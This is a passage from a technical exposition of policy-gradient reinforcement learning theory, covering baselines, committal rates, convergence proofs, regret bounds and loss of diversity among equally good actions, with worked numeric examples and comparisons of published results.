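They then proved that the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on a worse action when a higher-variance baseline would not. The proof uses the same three rewards and starts from equal action probabilities, where b* is 0.57. The reward of 0.7 exceeds this baseline, so sampling that action raises its logit. As the action becomes more likely, its own reward counts for less in b*, which falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. Its reward therefore always exceeds the baseline by at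 least 0.13, and its logit rises by at least 0.13 × α each time. As in the two-action case, the policy has a positive probability of sampling this action forever. Any constant baseline between 0.7 and 1 instead raises the logit of the best action when it is sampled and lowers the logit of any other action when that one is sampled. With such a baseline, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1, despite the higher variance.

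The probability of getting trapped can be positive but negligible. From the even split, the probability of sampling the 0.7 action for ever is about 0.5% with a step size of 1, but far below one in a billion with a step size of 0.025. This fits the good results of b* from that start. The theorem shows that the least noisy baseline isn't always the safest, but it doesn't show that b* is dangerous in ordinary use. The winning baseline is also impractical, because setting it between the best and second-best rewards requires knowing roughly what they are.

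### Tasks with many states

Chung and colleagues also looked for committal behaviour in gridworlds, simple mazes that the learner crosses square by square. The larger one was a 10 × 10 grid divided into four rooms. The learner started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. The far goal was still the best after discounting for distance, at about 0.87 against 0.54 and 0.27. They used the natural gradient with exact action values and shifted the minimum-variance baseline of every state up or down by the same amount.

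Averaged over 50 runs, policy entropy fell faster with the lower baselines, and returns were often worse. With a shift of −1, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave higher returns and kept more entropy, but the policy did not fully converge to the best route.

The results for the plain gradient were less consistent, and they don't support raising the baseline as a general solution. In a 5 × 5 grid with a nearby goal worth 0.8 and a farther one worth 1, policies with negative constant baselines converged faster but sometimes settled on the nearer goal. In the four rooms, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference when Chung and colleagues used exact action values. When they scaled the shifts to the size of the ordinary updates, the higher baselines again preserved more entropy but, unlike before, gave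 lower returns. They wrote that they did not fully understand the differences between the two gradients, and warned that a large enough baseline hurts performance by increasing variance.

### Why REINFORCE can look stuck without being trapped

The proofs of permanent failure apply to the natural gradient, not to plain REINFORCE. For REINFORCE with two actions, Chung and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the better action whatever the baseline, provided the step sizes decrease suitably. But convergence can take impractically long. In their three-action runs with REINFORCE and a step size of 0.5, some policies with the low baseline had not reached the best action when training stopped, even when they started with equal probabilities for all actions. When the initial logits were 0, 3 and 3, a few runs with b* had not reached it either.

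Learning can also get trapped for reasons unrelated to the baseline. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE with exact gradients, where there is no sampling noise and an unbiased baseline has no effect. In a bandit constructed for the paper, the best action starts with a probability of at least one in six, then loses nearly all of it while the expected reward rises steadily. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point does not prevent this.

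The best action can lose probability even under an exact gradient. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0 and have probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. REINFORCE changes each logit on average by α × π(a) × (Q(a) − V), where V is 0.82. The best action's logit rises by 0.018 × α, while the 0.9 action's rises by 0.064 × α because the policy samples that action eight times as often as the best one. After one exact step with α = 1, the best action's probability has dropped from 10% to 9.7%, although the expected reward has risen from 0.82 to 0.83. Most of the probability the 0.9 action gains comes from the worst action, but some comes from the best.

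### Chance drift between equally good actions

A policy can also lose an action that is just as good as the one it keeps. Suppose "party" earns 1, like "wedding", and the learner uses REINFORCE. Let p be the probability of "wedding" and L the gap between the two logits, which is also the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With b = 0, sampling "wedding" raises L by 2α(1 − p), and sampling "party" lowers it by 2αp. The mean and variance of the change are

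mean = p × 2α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2αp = 0

variance = p × 4α²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4α²p² = 4α²p(1 − p)

Neither word has an advantage, but L wanders at random. Once it is far in either direction, p is close to 0 or 1 and the variance is small, so the policy tends to stay there. At 99% "wedding" and a step size of 0.1, each "wedding" raises L by only 0.002, while a "party" would lower it by 0.198. These changes balance on average, but "party" comes up only once in a hundred samples. L takes about 100 updates to wander a distance of 1 near an even split, compared with about 2,500 at 99% and 25,000 at 99.9%.

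For small steps, we can treat L as a continuous random walk and calculate how soon a policy comes to favour one action. Starting from an even split with a step size of 0.1, a policy takes about 600 updates on average to first reach a 90/10 split, and about 5,900 to first reach 99/1. Multiplying the step size by 5 divides these times by 25.

The baseline controls this drift. For any constant b, the variance becomes 4α²(r − b)²p(1 − p). A baseline of −1 doubles r − b and makes the drift four times as fast, while a baseline of 0.5 makes it a quarter as fast. With b = V = 1, both updates are zero, so the policy keeps its current mixture. This requires noiseless rewards and an exact V. Reward noise with variance s² restores the drift, with variance 4α²s²p(1 − p). If the critic's estimate starts at 0, the policy also drifts until the estimate reaches 1.

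*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim, presented as a theorem, that REINFORCE with b = 0 and no KL penalty converges with probability 1 to a single one of several equally good actions. The calculation above contradicts this when only two equally good actions remain. L has zero mean change and bounded steps, and it keeps moving at every finite value, so in the long run it swings towards both extremes and settles at neither. The proof wrongly takes the average of exp(−u) to be at most one over the average of exp(u), where u is the change in the leading action's lead, when it is always at least that large. The difference may not be visible in a run of practical length, because a policy that stays at 99.9% for tens of thousands of updates looks the same as one that has converged.

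The natural gradient can lock a run onto one word permanently. With two equal rewards of 1, b = 0 and a step size of 1, about 82% of runs repeat the first word they sampled at every later step. The mean change in L is still zero, but the steps are no longer bounded.

### The comparison with genetic drift

Biologists call it genetic drift when a gene variant becomes more or less common in a finite population by chance alone. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, showed that the natural gradient with two actions follows much the same equation as a population with two competing variants, where the probability of an action plays the part of a variant's frequency. For small step sizes, the average change in p is

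α × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2) × (1 − 2p) × m

The part with r₁ − r₂ corresponds to natural selection and favours the better action. The other part corresponds to mutation and pushes p towards an even split. A random term, which corresponds to genetic drift, is added to this average. If both actions earn the same fixed reward r, the selection part is zero, m equals (r − b)², and the random term has a variance of about α²(r − b)²p(1 − p). If b also equals r, all three are zero, which agrees with the direct calculation for REINFORCE.

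Fabbricatore and Palyulin conclude that large learning rates push the policy away from certainty, whereas Chung and colleagues found that larger steps trapped more runs. The equation assumes that each update is small. Under the natural gradient, rare samples cause large updates when the policy is nearly certain, so the equation cannot rule out the traps there.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply the same comparison to GRPO. They sort a language model's answers to a prompt into a few ways of solving it and treat each way as one action. Because GRPO samples a finite group of answers, its updates scatter around their expected direction. The scatter is smaller with larger groups and fades as the policy nears certainty. Unlike a genetic variant, which can die out, an action under a softmax policy always keeps some probability. Under REINFORCE, the variance of the change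 in p is proportional to the cube of p(1 − p), rather than to p(1 − p) as in the standard genetic model, so the policy slows down long before it could lose an action.

Chance is not the only force if some actions are worse. Suppose "wedding" and "party" both earn 1 and a third word earns 0. REINFORCE then changes the log-odds of "wedding" against "party" by an average of

α × (π(wedding) − π(party)) × π(third word)

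While the learner is eliminating the bad word, whichever good word is more likely increases its lead. This effect is part of the average update, so no unbiased baseline removes it, not even an exact V. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their noise-free equations for GRPO, where the correct solution that starts out most likely eventually dominates. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes that GRPO preserves the proportions between correct solutions, except for changes due to chance. The two analyses seem to disagree because they use different dynamics. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, the log-odds between two actions change by the difference in their scores, as they do under the natural gradient, while Rad and colleagues use the plain gradient with respect to the logits.

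When all actions start equally likely, chance determines which one takes the early lead. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a small, initially uniform softmax policy on a problem with three correct outputs and several incorrect ones. The policy collapsed onto whichever correct output the early samples happened to favour. The paper describes the loss of an output as irreversible once its probability is far below one over the number of samples per update. With 8 samples and a probability of 0.1%, the output appears in fewer than one update in a hundred. It can in principle recover, but most training runs are too short for that.

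### Signs to look for in a training run

The clearest sign is that runs with the same starting policy but different random seeds settle on different actions. If these actions earn different rewards, some runs have settled on a worse one, and a low baseline is a plausible cause. If they earn the same reward, chance drift alone can explain the result. If every seed settles on the same inferior action, a biased update or the slow exact-gradient dynamics that Huang and colleagues describe is a more likely cause than sampling luck.

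The problem can easily go unnoticed with only a few seeds. At the 5% failure rate in the two-action experiment, ten runs would show no failure 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a 22% failure rate, 13 runs are enough.

Within a single run, the main warning sign is an action's probability rising after a mediocre reward. Logging r − b for each sample, along with the sampled action's probability before and after the update, makes this visible. With an accurate V, r − b averages about zero in each state. If nearly all the values are positive, the baseline is too low and the learner is reinforcing whatever it samples. This often happens at the start of training, when the critic's estimate begins at 0 and all the rewards are positive. The policy can become nearly deterministic during those first updates, and may then keep choosing a worse action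 even after the critic becomes accurate.

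## When learning is guaranteed to reach the best action

With b = 0, both the natural gradient and REINFORCE increase the probability of whichever action they sample, but only the natural gradient can keep choosing "party" forever. They differ in how quickly repeated samples of one action push its probability toward 1, and that speed determines whether a method can be guaranteed to reach the best action.

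### The limit on how fast a policy may commit

Mei, Dai, Xiao and colleagues introduced the committal rate as a measure of this speed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021). To find it for an action a, fix the starting policy and the rewards, suppose that the policy samples a at every step, and follow 1 − π(a), the probability left for all the other actions. The committal rate is the largest power κ (strictly, the supremum) for which

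t^κ × (1 − π(a) after t samples)

stays bounded as t grows. If the leftover probability shrinks like 1/t, the committal rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the committal rate is infinite.

The chance that a run samples a at every step is the product of a's probabilities at those steps. This infinite product stays above zero exactly when the probabilities of sampling other actions add up to a finite total. The boundary is 1/t, whose sum is infinite, while the sum of 1/t to any power above 1, such as 1/t², is finite.

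Suppose a policy keeps sampling one action, and the total probability of the other actions at step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of sampling only that action for the first T steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1). This is 1% after 99 steps and tends to zero, so the policy must eventually sample another action. If the total probability of the other actions is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance never falls below 1/2, so at least half of all training runs never sample another action.

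A committal rate above 1 is harmful only when the action is worse than the best one. With the natural gradient and a constant baseline of 0.75, the policy can commit to "wedding" exponentially fast but never to "party". A low committal rate does not guarantee learning either. An exact Q baseline with no correction term has a committal rate of zero because the policy never moves.

### Sampling "wedding" every time

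The table shows the definition applied to "wedding" (reward 1) and "party" (reward 0.5), starting from an even split with a step size of 1. The percentages come from applying the update rule step by step.

| Method | Baseline | Probability left for "party" after t samples of "wedding" | After 100 | After 10,000 | Committal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0 | shrinks like exp(−t) | about 10^−44 | practically 0 | infinite |
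| Natural gradient | V | about 2/t | 1.9% | 0.02% | 1 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | about 1/(2t) | 0.50% | 0.005% | 1 |
| REINFORCE | V | about 0.71/√t | 7.5% | 0.71% | 1/2 |

Each row follows from how much one sample widens the gap L between the two logits. If p is the probability of "wedding", then 1 − p is about exp(−L) when p is close to 1.

With the natural gradient and b = 0, each sample adds α/p to L, which is at least α. L therefore grows in proportion to t, and exp(−L) shrinks exponentially.

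With the natural gradient and b = V, the reward exceeds the baseline by only 0.5 × (1 − p), so each sample adds about 0.5 × α × exp(−L) to L. This increases exp(L) by about 0.5 × α, so exp(L) grows in proportion to t and 1 − p shrinks like 1/t. REINFORCE with b = 0 converges at the same rate because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the updates even though the reward stays well above the baseline.

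REINFORCE with b = V has both brakes. Each sample adds

2α × 0.5 × (1 − p) × (1 − p) = α × (1 − p)²

to L, or about α × exp(−2L). Each sample then adds about 2α to exp(2L), so exp(2L) is about 2αt and the leftover probability is about 1/√(2αt). For two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, the general form is 1/√(4αΔt). The computed percentages agree: a hundredfold increase in samples cuts the leftover probability by a factor of 10.5 in this row and by about 100 in the two rows above it. This slow rate applies only to an unbroken run of "wedding". Ordinary training also includes samples of "party", each of which pushes the policy further towards "wedding".

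If the policy samples "party" every time instead, both rows with b = 0 keep their rates, but with b = V "party" loses probability at every step. A state-value baseline can reinforce a mediocre action only when a worse action lowers V. If there is a third word with a reward of 0, "party" gains probability whenever the third word is more likely than "wedding". The reward for "party" then exceeds V by at most half the combined probability of the other two words, so under the natural gradient its committal rate is still at most 1.

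### Why the state value rescues the natural gradient

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) turned this comparison into a convergence proof in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. Coauthors Wesley Chung and Valentin Thomas had also worked on the earlier experiments with shifted baselines.

They first showed that variance cannot explain the difference between the first two rows of the table. At 99% "wedding" and a step size of 1, the average squared change in the sampled logit is 26.0 with b = 0 and 24.5 with b = V. At 99.9%, the figures are 251 and 249.5. Both grow without limit as the policy nears certainty, because nearly all of the variance comes from the rare samples of "party", whose updates the natural gradient divides by a tiny probability. The baseline hardly changes those updates, but it greatly changes the common ones, which determine how fast the policy commits.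 At 99%, each sample of "wedding" adds 1.01 to its logit with b = 0 and 0.005 with b = V.

The proof of convergence rests on two lemmas. In the simplest case the rewards are fixed, V is exact and the step size α is any positive constant. Every update then raises an action that earns more than V or lowers one that earns less, so the expected reward never falls. The first lemma gives a minimum for the average rise per step:

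average rise ≥ α / (1 + α) × π(best action) × (reward of best action − V)²

Suppose α is 1 and "wedding" has a probability of 10%, so V is 0.55. The formula guarantees that V rises by at least 0.010 on average. Sampling "wedding" raises its probability to 91%, and sampling "party" raises the probability of "wedding" to 10.5%. Weighted by the probability of each sample, the average rise in V is 0.043.

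The second lemma shows that, with probability 1, the best action's probability stays above some positive number c for the whole run. This keeps the guaranteed minimum rise from shrinking to nothing, since that minimum shrinks with the best action's probability. The expected reward V cannot rise forever, so it settles, and the policy then concentrates on actions of equal reward. Suppose, for contradiction, that those actions are not the best ones. Because the policy commits no faster than 1/t, it keeps sampling the better actions, and each such sample makes a better action more likely. Eventually V rises above the reward of the actions the policy settled on, and they start to lose probability, which contradicts the assumption that the policy settled on them.

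Together, the lemmas give the convergence rate. Let δ be the best reward minus V. On average, δ shrinks by at least a constant times δ² per step. The reciprocal of a quantity that shrinks this way grows by at least that constant per step, so δ falls at least as fast as 1/t. Safety comes with slower convergence than the natural gradient achieves with exact gradients, where there is no sampling noise and convergence is exponentially fast.

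Noisy rewards weaken the result considerably. A good action can by chance earn less than V, and the update then makes it less likely. To keep the average rise positive, Mei, Chung and colleagues set the step size at each step to

α = π(a) × |r(a) − V| / (8 × R²)

where a is the sampled action, r(a) its true average reward and R the largest possible size of a reward. No learner knows r(a) or the true V in advance, so this rule is a device for the proof rather than a usable algorithm. It also multiplies by π(a), which exactly cancels the natural gradient's division by π(a). With noisy rewards, then, the theorem covers a learner without the enormous rare updates that make the natural gradient distinctive.

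### Many states and a very long plateau

Mei, Chung and colleagues extended the fixed-reward result to tasks with a finite number of states. At each step, the learner samples a state from those the current policy visits, samples an action there, and changes that action's logit by α × (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / π(a|s), using the exact values of Q and V. Under this update, the expected return from every state never falls, and the shortfall again shrinks like 1/t.

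The theorem requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state of an episode. A robot that always starts from the same pose does not meet this condition. The constant in front of 1/t is also very large. It contains the number of states and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 million. The constant also depends on c, the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training, and the second lemma shows only that c is above zero.

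Their simulation shows the effect of a small c. They used a bandit with 20 actions, in which the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95. The noise was much larger than this difference, with the best action giving a reward of either −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability. The policy started with about 88% probability on the second-best action. The expected reward quickly reached 0.95 and stayed there for about 8 million updates before the policy moved to the best action. An observer could not have told from the first few million updates whether the policy was permanently stuck.

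From a uniform start with fixed rewards, the average shortfall over 20 runs did fall roughly like 1/t, as the theorem predicts.

### REINFORCE without any baseline

REINFORCE with b = 0 has a committal rate of 1, so it should be able to reach the best action unaided. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that it does so with probability 1, with noisy rewards and a small constant step size. Earlier proofs relied on shrinking the step size over time or on other methods of controlling the noise.

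Their main finding is that the noise fades by itself. When "wedding" goes from 99% to 99.9%, the length of the exact gradient falls from 0.0070 to 0.0007, and the average squared length of a sampled update falls from 0.0051 to 0.0005. Under the natural gradient the same quantity grew tenfold. The curvature of the expected reward, which determines how much damage a noisy step can do, also shrinks with the gradient. Progress per step and damage per step therefore shrink together, and a small enough constant step size keeps progress ahead at every stage of training. Their proof uses the step size

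α = Δ² / (40 × K^1.5 × R³)

where K is the number of actions and Δ the smallest difference between any two average rewards. For the two words this is 0.0022.

In this analysis, a baseline improves only the constants. It replaces the magnitude of the rewards with the magnitude of r − b. With b = 0.75, the largest magnitude drops from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the bound on the noise by a factor of 16.

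In one experiment by Mei, Zhong and colleagues, REINFORCE left its plateau later with the running average of past rewards as its baseline than with no baseline. There were 10 actions, the step size was 0.01, and the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%. The researchers explain that the average soon equals the dominant action's reward, so the best action's reward exceeds the baseline only slightly, and sampling that action raises its logit less than it would without a baseline.

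That explanation is incomplete, because this baseline does not change the average update. Suppose the policy picks the best action, which earns 1, with a probability of 2%, and the dominant action earns 0.95. With b = 0, each sample of the best action raises its logit by 0.98 × α, and each of the far more frequent samples of the dominant action lowers it by 0.019 × α. With b = 0.95, the changes are +0.049 × α and 0. The average change is 0.00098 × α in both cases, so the difference must come from the noise. The larger random steps with b = 0 probably let some runs leave the plateau early, in which case committal behaviour helps learning.

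### Any constant step size, in theory

*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proves that REINFORCE with b = 0 reaches the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, not just small ones, provided that no two actions have the same average reward.

The first half of the proof shows that the policy cannot end up sampling only one action, a. Suppose it did. Each further sample of a would change its logit by at most α × R × (1 − π(a)), where 1 − π(a) is the total probability of the other actions. Since the policy samples those actions only finitely often, their probabilities have a finite sum over the whole run. The changes to a's logit therefore have a finite sum too, so its logit stays bounded, as do the others. Every action's probability then stays above some positive number, so the policy would sample every action infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

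At least two actions therefore keep recurring. The reward of the worst of them is eventually below V, so its logit drifts down, and the best action's logit cannot stay below it forever. The same argument then applies to the next worst action, and so on until only the best is left.

The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Mei, Dai and colleagues ran REINFORCE on four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, using ten random seeds for each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best action after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. The formula from the earlier paper would have allowed a step size of about 0.00007.

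In the two-word example with b = 0 and a step size of 100, half of all runs sample "party" first. Starting from an even split, that one sample widens the logit gap by 50 and lowers the probability of "wedding" to about 2 × 10^−22. These runs will still eventually sample "wedding" with probability 1, but each further sample of "party" makes "wedding" less likely, and half of these runs would need more than 10^49 further samples before doing so.

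So the natural gradient needs a suitable baseline to guarantee that it reaches the best action, while REINFORCE does not. That baseline can be something other than V, as Chung and colleagues showed with constant baselines, but it must keep the policy from committing to a worse action faster than 1/t. The softmax gradient already does this for REINFORCE, whose baseline affects how long learning takes and how large a step is safe.

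### Which step sizes keep the losses small

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over a run compared with always choosing the best action. If the shortfall at step t shrinks like 1/t, regret grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, which is the slowest possible growth for a learner that does not know the rewards.

Convergence with probability 1 does not guarantee low average regret, because a few very slow runs can dominate the average. With REINFORCE and b = 0, the probability of "wedding" after t consecutive samples of "party" is about 1/(αt), so the chance that such a streak lasts T steps shrinks like T^(−1/α). Each step of a streak adds 0.5 to the regret, so these streaks add an amount proportional to T^(1 − 1/α) to the average regret. This amount shrinks to zero as T grows if the step size is 0.5, but grows like √T if the step size is 2. With b = V, these streaks don't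 occur, because every sample of "party" makes "party" less likely.

In *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that with two actions, there is a sharp threshold for the constant step size, proportional to the difference between the actions' rewards. Regret is always logarithmic below this threshold, but above it, regret on some problems grows as a power of the number of steps. Choosing a safe constant step size therefore requires knowing or estimating how close the rewards of the two best actions are. They showed that with K > 2 actions, the step size must also shrink in proportion to 1/K.

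Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved logarithmic regret for step sizes of that order. For rewards and baselines between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

α ≤ Δ / (2K)

where Δ is now the difference between the best action and the second best. Their theorem covers REINFORCE with any baseline that the learner fixes before it samples the action, including zero, the exact V, a running average and a badly trained critic. For the two words the limit is 0.125. At that step size, their bound on the average regret after 10,000 steps with b = 0 is about 55, compared with 2,500 for a policy that stays at an even split.

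The bound weakens quickly as the number of actions, K, grows, because it contains a constant exponential in K. With ten actions, nine of which have rewards 0.5 below the best, the largest step size this condition allows is 0.025, and the constant alone is about 4.5 million. A learner that chose a wrong action every time would take about 9 million steps to lose that much reward.

Two papers by Tor Lattimore suggest that part of this weakness is real. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) studies a continuous-time version of REINFORCE with b = 0 on a problem with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. While the policy abandons the bad actions, whichever good one is ahead extends its lead, just as it does with two equally good words and a bad one. By the time the bad actions are gone, one of the two good actions has nearly all the probability. If it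 is the slightly worse one, the learner has to recover from a policy that rarely tries the better one. Unless the step size is of order Δ² or smaller, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

This does not contradict Jia and Ouyang's condition, which allows step sizes of order Δ/K. Lattimore's construction needs a number of actions that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so for a fixed K it shows large losses only over a period exponentially long in K. Jia and Ouyang's exponential constant allows for such losses.

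In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore carried the positive half of this work over to ordinary discrete updates. If the step size is at most

Δ² / (120 × D × ln(nK))

where n is the number of steps and D the difference between the best and worst actions, regret is at most of order K × ln K × ln n / α. This grows far more slowly with the number of actions than Jia and Ouyang's bound does, but the steps must be tiny. The same paper reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small flaw in Mei, Zhong and colleagues' argument for logarithmic regret. Corrected, the argument probably gives a power of the logarithm instead.

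The table compares the conditions for the two words over 10,000 steps.

| Source | Method and baseline | Largest step size covered | Guarantee | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, Chung and colleagues | natural gradient, exact V, fixed rewards | any constant | best action | allowed |
| Mei, Zhong and colleagues | REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.0022 | best action | excluded |
| *Small steps no more* | REINFORCE, no baseline | any constant | best action | excluded |
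| Jia and Ouyang | REINFORCE, any baseline fixed before sampling | 0.125 | best action and logarithmic regret | only among worse actions |
| Lattimore | REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.0004 | low regret over the chosen number of steps | allowed |

### Ties, imperfect critics and neural networks

When several actions tie for best, a guarantee about reward does not determine how the policy divides its probability among them. Lattimore's bound holds whether the policy keeps two perfect words in balance or drops one of them. Mei, Zhong and colleagues describe the same growing lead among tied actions under exact gradients, but do not prove that it also occurs with sampled updates.

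The natural gradient's guarantee also assumes an exact V, and it no longer holds if the critic's estimate stays even slightly too low. If the estimate remains 0.01 below V, then sampling "party" makes it more likely once its probability exceeds 98%. The increase in its logit per sample approaches 0.01 × α instead of zero, so the policy can again commit to "party" exponentially fast. An error that fades is less serious. Suppose the critic starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each reward, the step size is 1, and the policy samples only "party". The errors are 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on, which add up to 5. The probability of "party" then levels off at about 99.7%, so "wedding" still comes up about once in 360 samples. Mei, Chung and colleagues left open the general effect of estimated baselines.

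Nearly all of these proofs concern tabular policies, in which every action has its own logit in every state. In a neural network, actions share parameters, so raising one logit changes others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest case of sharing, in which each logit is a weighted sum of a few fixed features of the action. In one of the paper's bandits, four actions with two features each earn rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. From some starting points, the policy settles on the action worth 8 instead of the one worth 9. To reach the best action, the shared weights would have to pass through a region where the policy favours worse actions and the expected reward falls.

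In another of their examples, learning fails from some starting points even though a weighted sum of the features reproduces the rewards exactly. These failures occur with exact gradients, which no unbiased baseline can change. Lin and colleagues also identified conditions on the features under which sampled REINFORCE does reach the best action, at any constant step size. One condition is that some weighted sum of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards.

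None of these results apply to PPO. The proofs assume one update per sampled action, while PPO takes several clipped steps on each batch, usually with a neural network and a learned critic. The committal rate can still help explain why a PPO run got stuck, but no theorem here guarantees that the run will recover.

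## Estimating how deterministic the policy will become

The convergence theorems describe the limit of infinite training. After a run of ordinary length, the policy still gives "party" some probability, and we can calculate how much when there are two actions.

### How fast the better action takes over

With V as the baseline, the advantage of "wedding" is (1 − p) × Δ, where p is its probability and Δ is the difference between the two rewards, here 0.5. The advantage never reaches zero, so the better action keeps gaining probability throughout training.

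REINFORCE changes each logit on average by α × π(a) × (Q(a) − V). The "wedding" logit rises by α × p(1 − p) × Δ and the "party" logit falls by the same amount, so the gap L between them, which is also the log-odds of "wedding", grows by 2αΔ × p(1 − p) per step. For small steps we can treat this as continuous change. Since p(1 − p) equals 1 / (2 + 2 cosh L), where cosh L is the average of exp(L) and exp(−L),

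(2 + 2 cosh L) dL = 2αΔ dt

Starting from even odds, where L = 0, integration gives

2L + 2 sinh L = 2αΔt

where sinh L is half the difference between exp(L) and exp(−L). With a step size of 0.1, t is 20 × (L + sinh L). The table gives the resulting number of steps, with two other methods for comparison.

| Probability of "wedding" | Entropy | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, advantage divided by standard deviation | Natural gradient |
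|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 133 | 27 | 44 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 1,082 | 98 | 92 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 10,128 | 316 | 138 |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 184 |

Once L is large, sinh L is close to exp(L)/2, and the probability left for "party" is about 1/(2αΔt). Cutting that probability by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many steps. The loss in expected reward is Δ times that probability, or about 1/(2αt), which doesn't depend on the reward gap Δ. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds of this 1/t form for exact REINFORCE with any number of actions and a single best one.

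A poor starting policy can delay convergence to the best action. By symmetry, a policy that starts with 1% on "wedding" needs 1,082 steps to reach an even split. With K actions, Wang and colleagues found weak starting policies from which the delay is at least of order 1/x^(K−1), where x is the initial probability of the best action. During that delay, the policy can be nearly deterministic while favoring a suboptimal action.

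The fourth column shows the effect of a common extra step, dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does. For two actions and a large group, this standard deviation is Δ × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it cancels the reward gap, so L grows by 2α × √(p(1 − p)) per step, and the leftover probability shrinks like 1/t² instead of 1/t. Under the exact natural gradient, L grows by a constant αΔ per step and the leftover probability shrinks exponentially.

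None of these columns depends on which state-only baseline the learner subtracts, because all such baselines give the same average update. The baseline does change how much each sample contributes to that average. When the probability of "wedding" is 99% and b = V, nearly all the progress comes from the 1% of samples that are "party".

Individual runs scatter around the calculated path and stay closest to it with small steps, large batches and a low-noise baseline. Switching to a different unbiased baseline does not move the path towards a more mixed policy. ACTDE doesn't follow this path because it changes the average update.

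Part of the calculation carries over to neural networks. For rewards of 1 and 0, Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, write the policy gradient on a prompt as J(1 − J) times the difference between two directions, where J is the probability of a correct answer. The directions are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. The factor J(1 − J) corresponds to p(1 − p) in the two-word case, so the signal from a prompt fades as the model learns to answer it correctly. The predicted number of steps does not carry over, because the two directions also change as shared parameters change.

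### When two actions are equally good

When "wedding" and "party" both earn a reward of 1 and a third word earns 0, the exact gradient widens the lead of whichever good word is already more likely, as noted in the discussion of chance drift. A conserved quantity shows how much the lead widens.

Call the logits of the good words θ₁ and θ₂. Under the exact gradient, θ₁ rises at the rate α × π₁ × (1 − V), so exp(−θ₁) falls at the rate exp(−θ₁) × α × π₁ × (1 − V). Since π₁ is exp(θ₁)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over all words, the exponentials cancel and leave α × (1 − V)/Z. The rate for exp(−θ₂) is identical. The difference

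exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂)

therefore stays constant throughout training.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and showed that the likelier action's lead always grows, but left open whether it ends with all the probability. It does, because the exact gradient also keeps the sum of the logits constant. As the third word's logit falls without limit, at least one good word's logit must rise without limit, so its exp(−θ) approaches zero. This can only happen to the likelier word, because the other word's exp(−θ) is always larger by a constant amount. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows without bound. The only exception is an exact tie at the start, which persists under the exact gradient, but in practice sampling noise breaks the tie and adds random drift.

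The two constants also determine the numbers. The table starts from probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the last column assumes a step size of 0.1.

| Third word | "Wedding" | "Party" | Ratio of the good words | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 | 90 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 13 | 5,600 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 2.5% | 38 | 52,000 |

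The probability of "party" rises at first, because it gains some of the probability that the bad word loses, but it ends well below its starting level. Most of the drop comes late, when the expected reward can hardly increase any further. Between the third row and the last, the expected reward rises by 0.0099 while the probability of "party" falls from 17% to 2.5%. The ratio depends only on the starting policy and the current failure rate, so a smaller step size delays the loss of variety but doesn't change how much remains at a given success rate. Stopping training earlier does preserve some variety.

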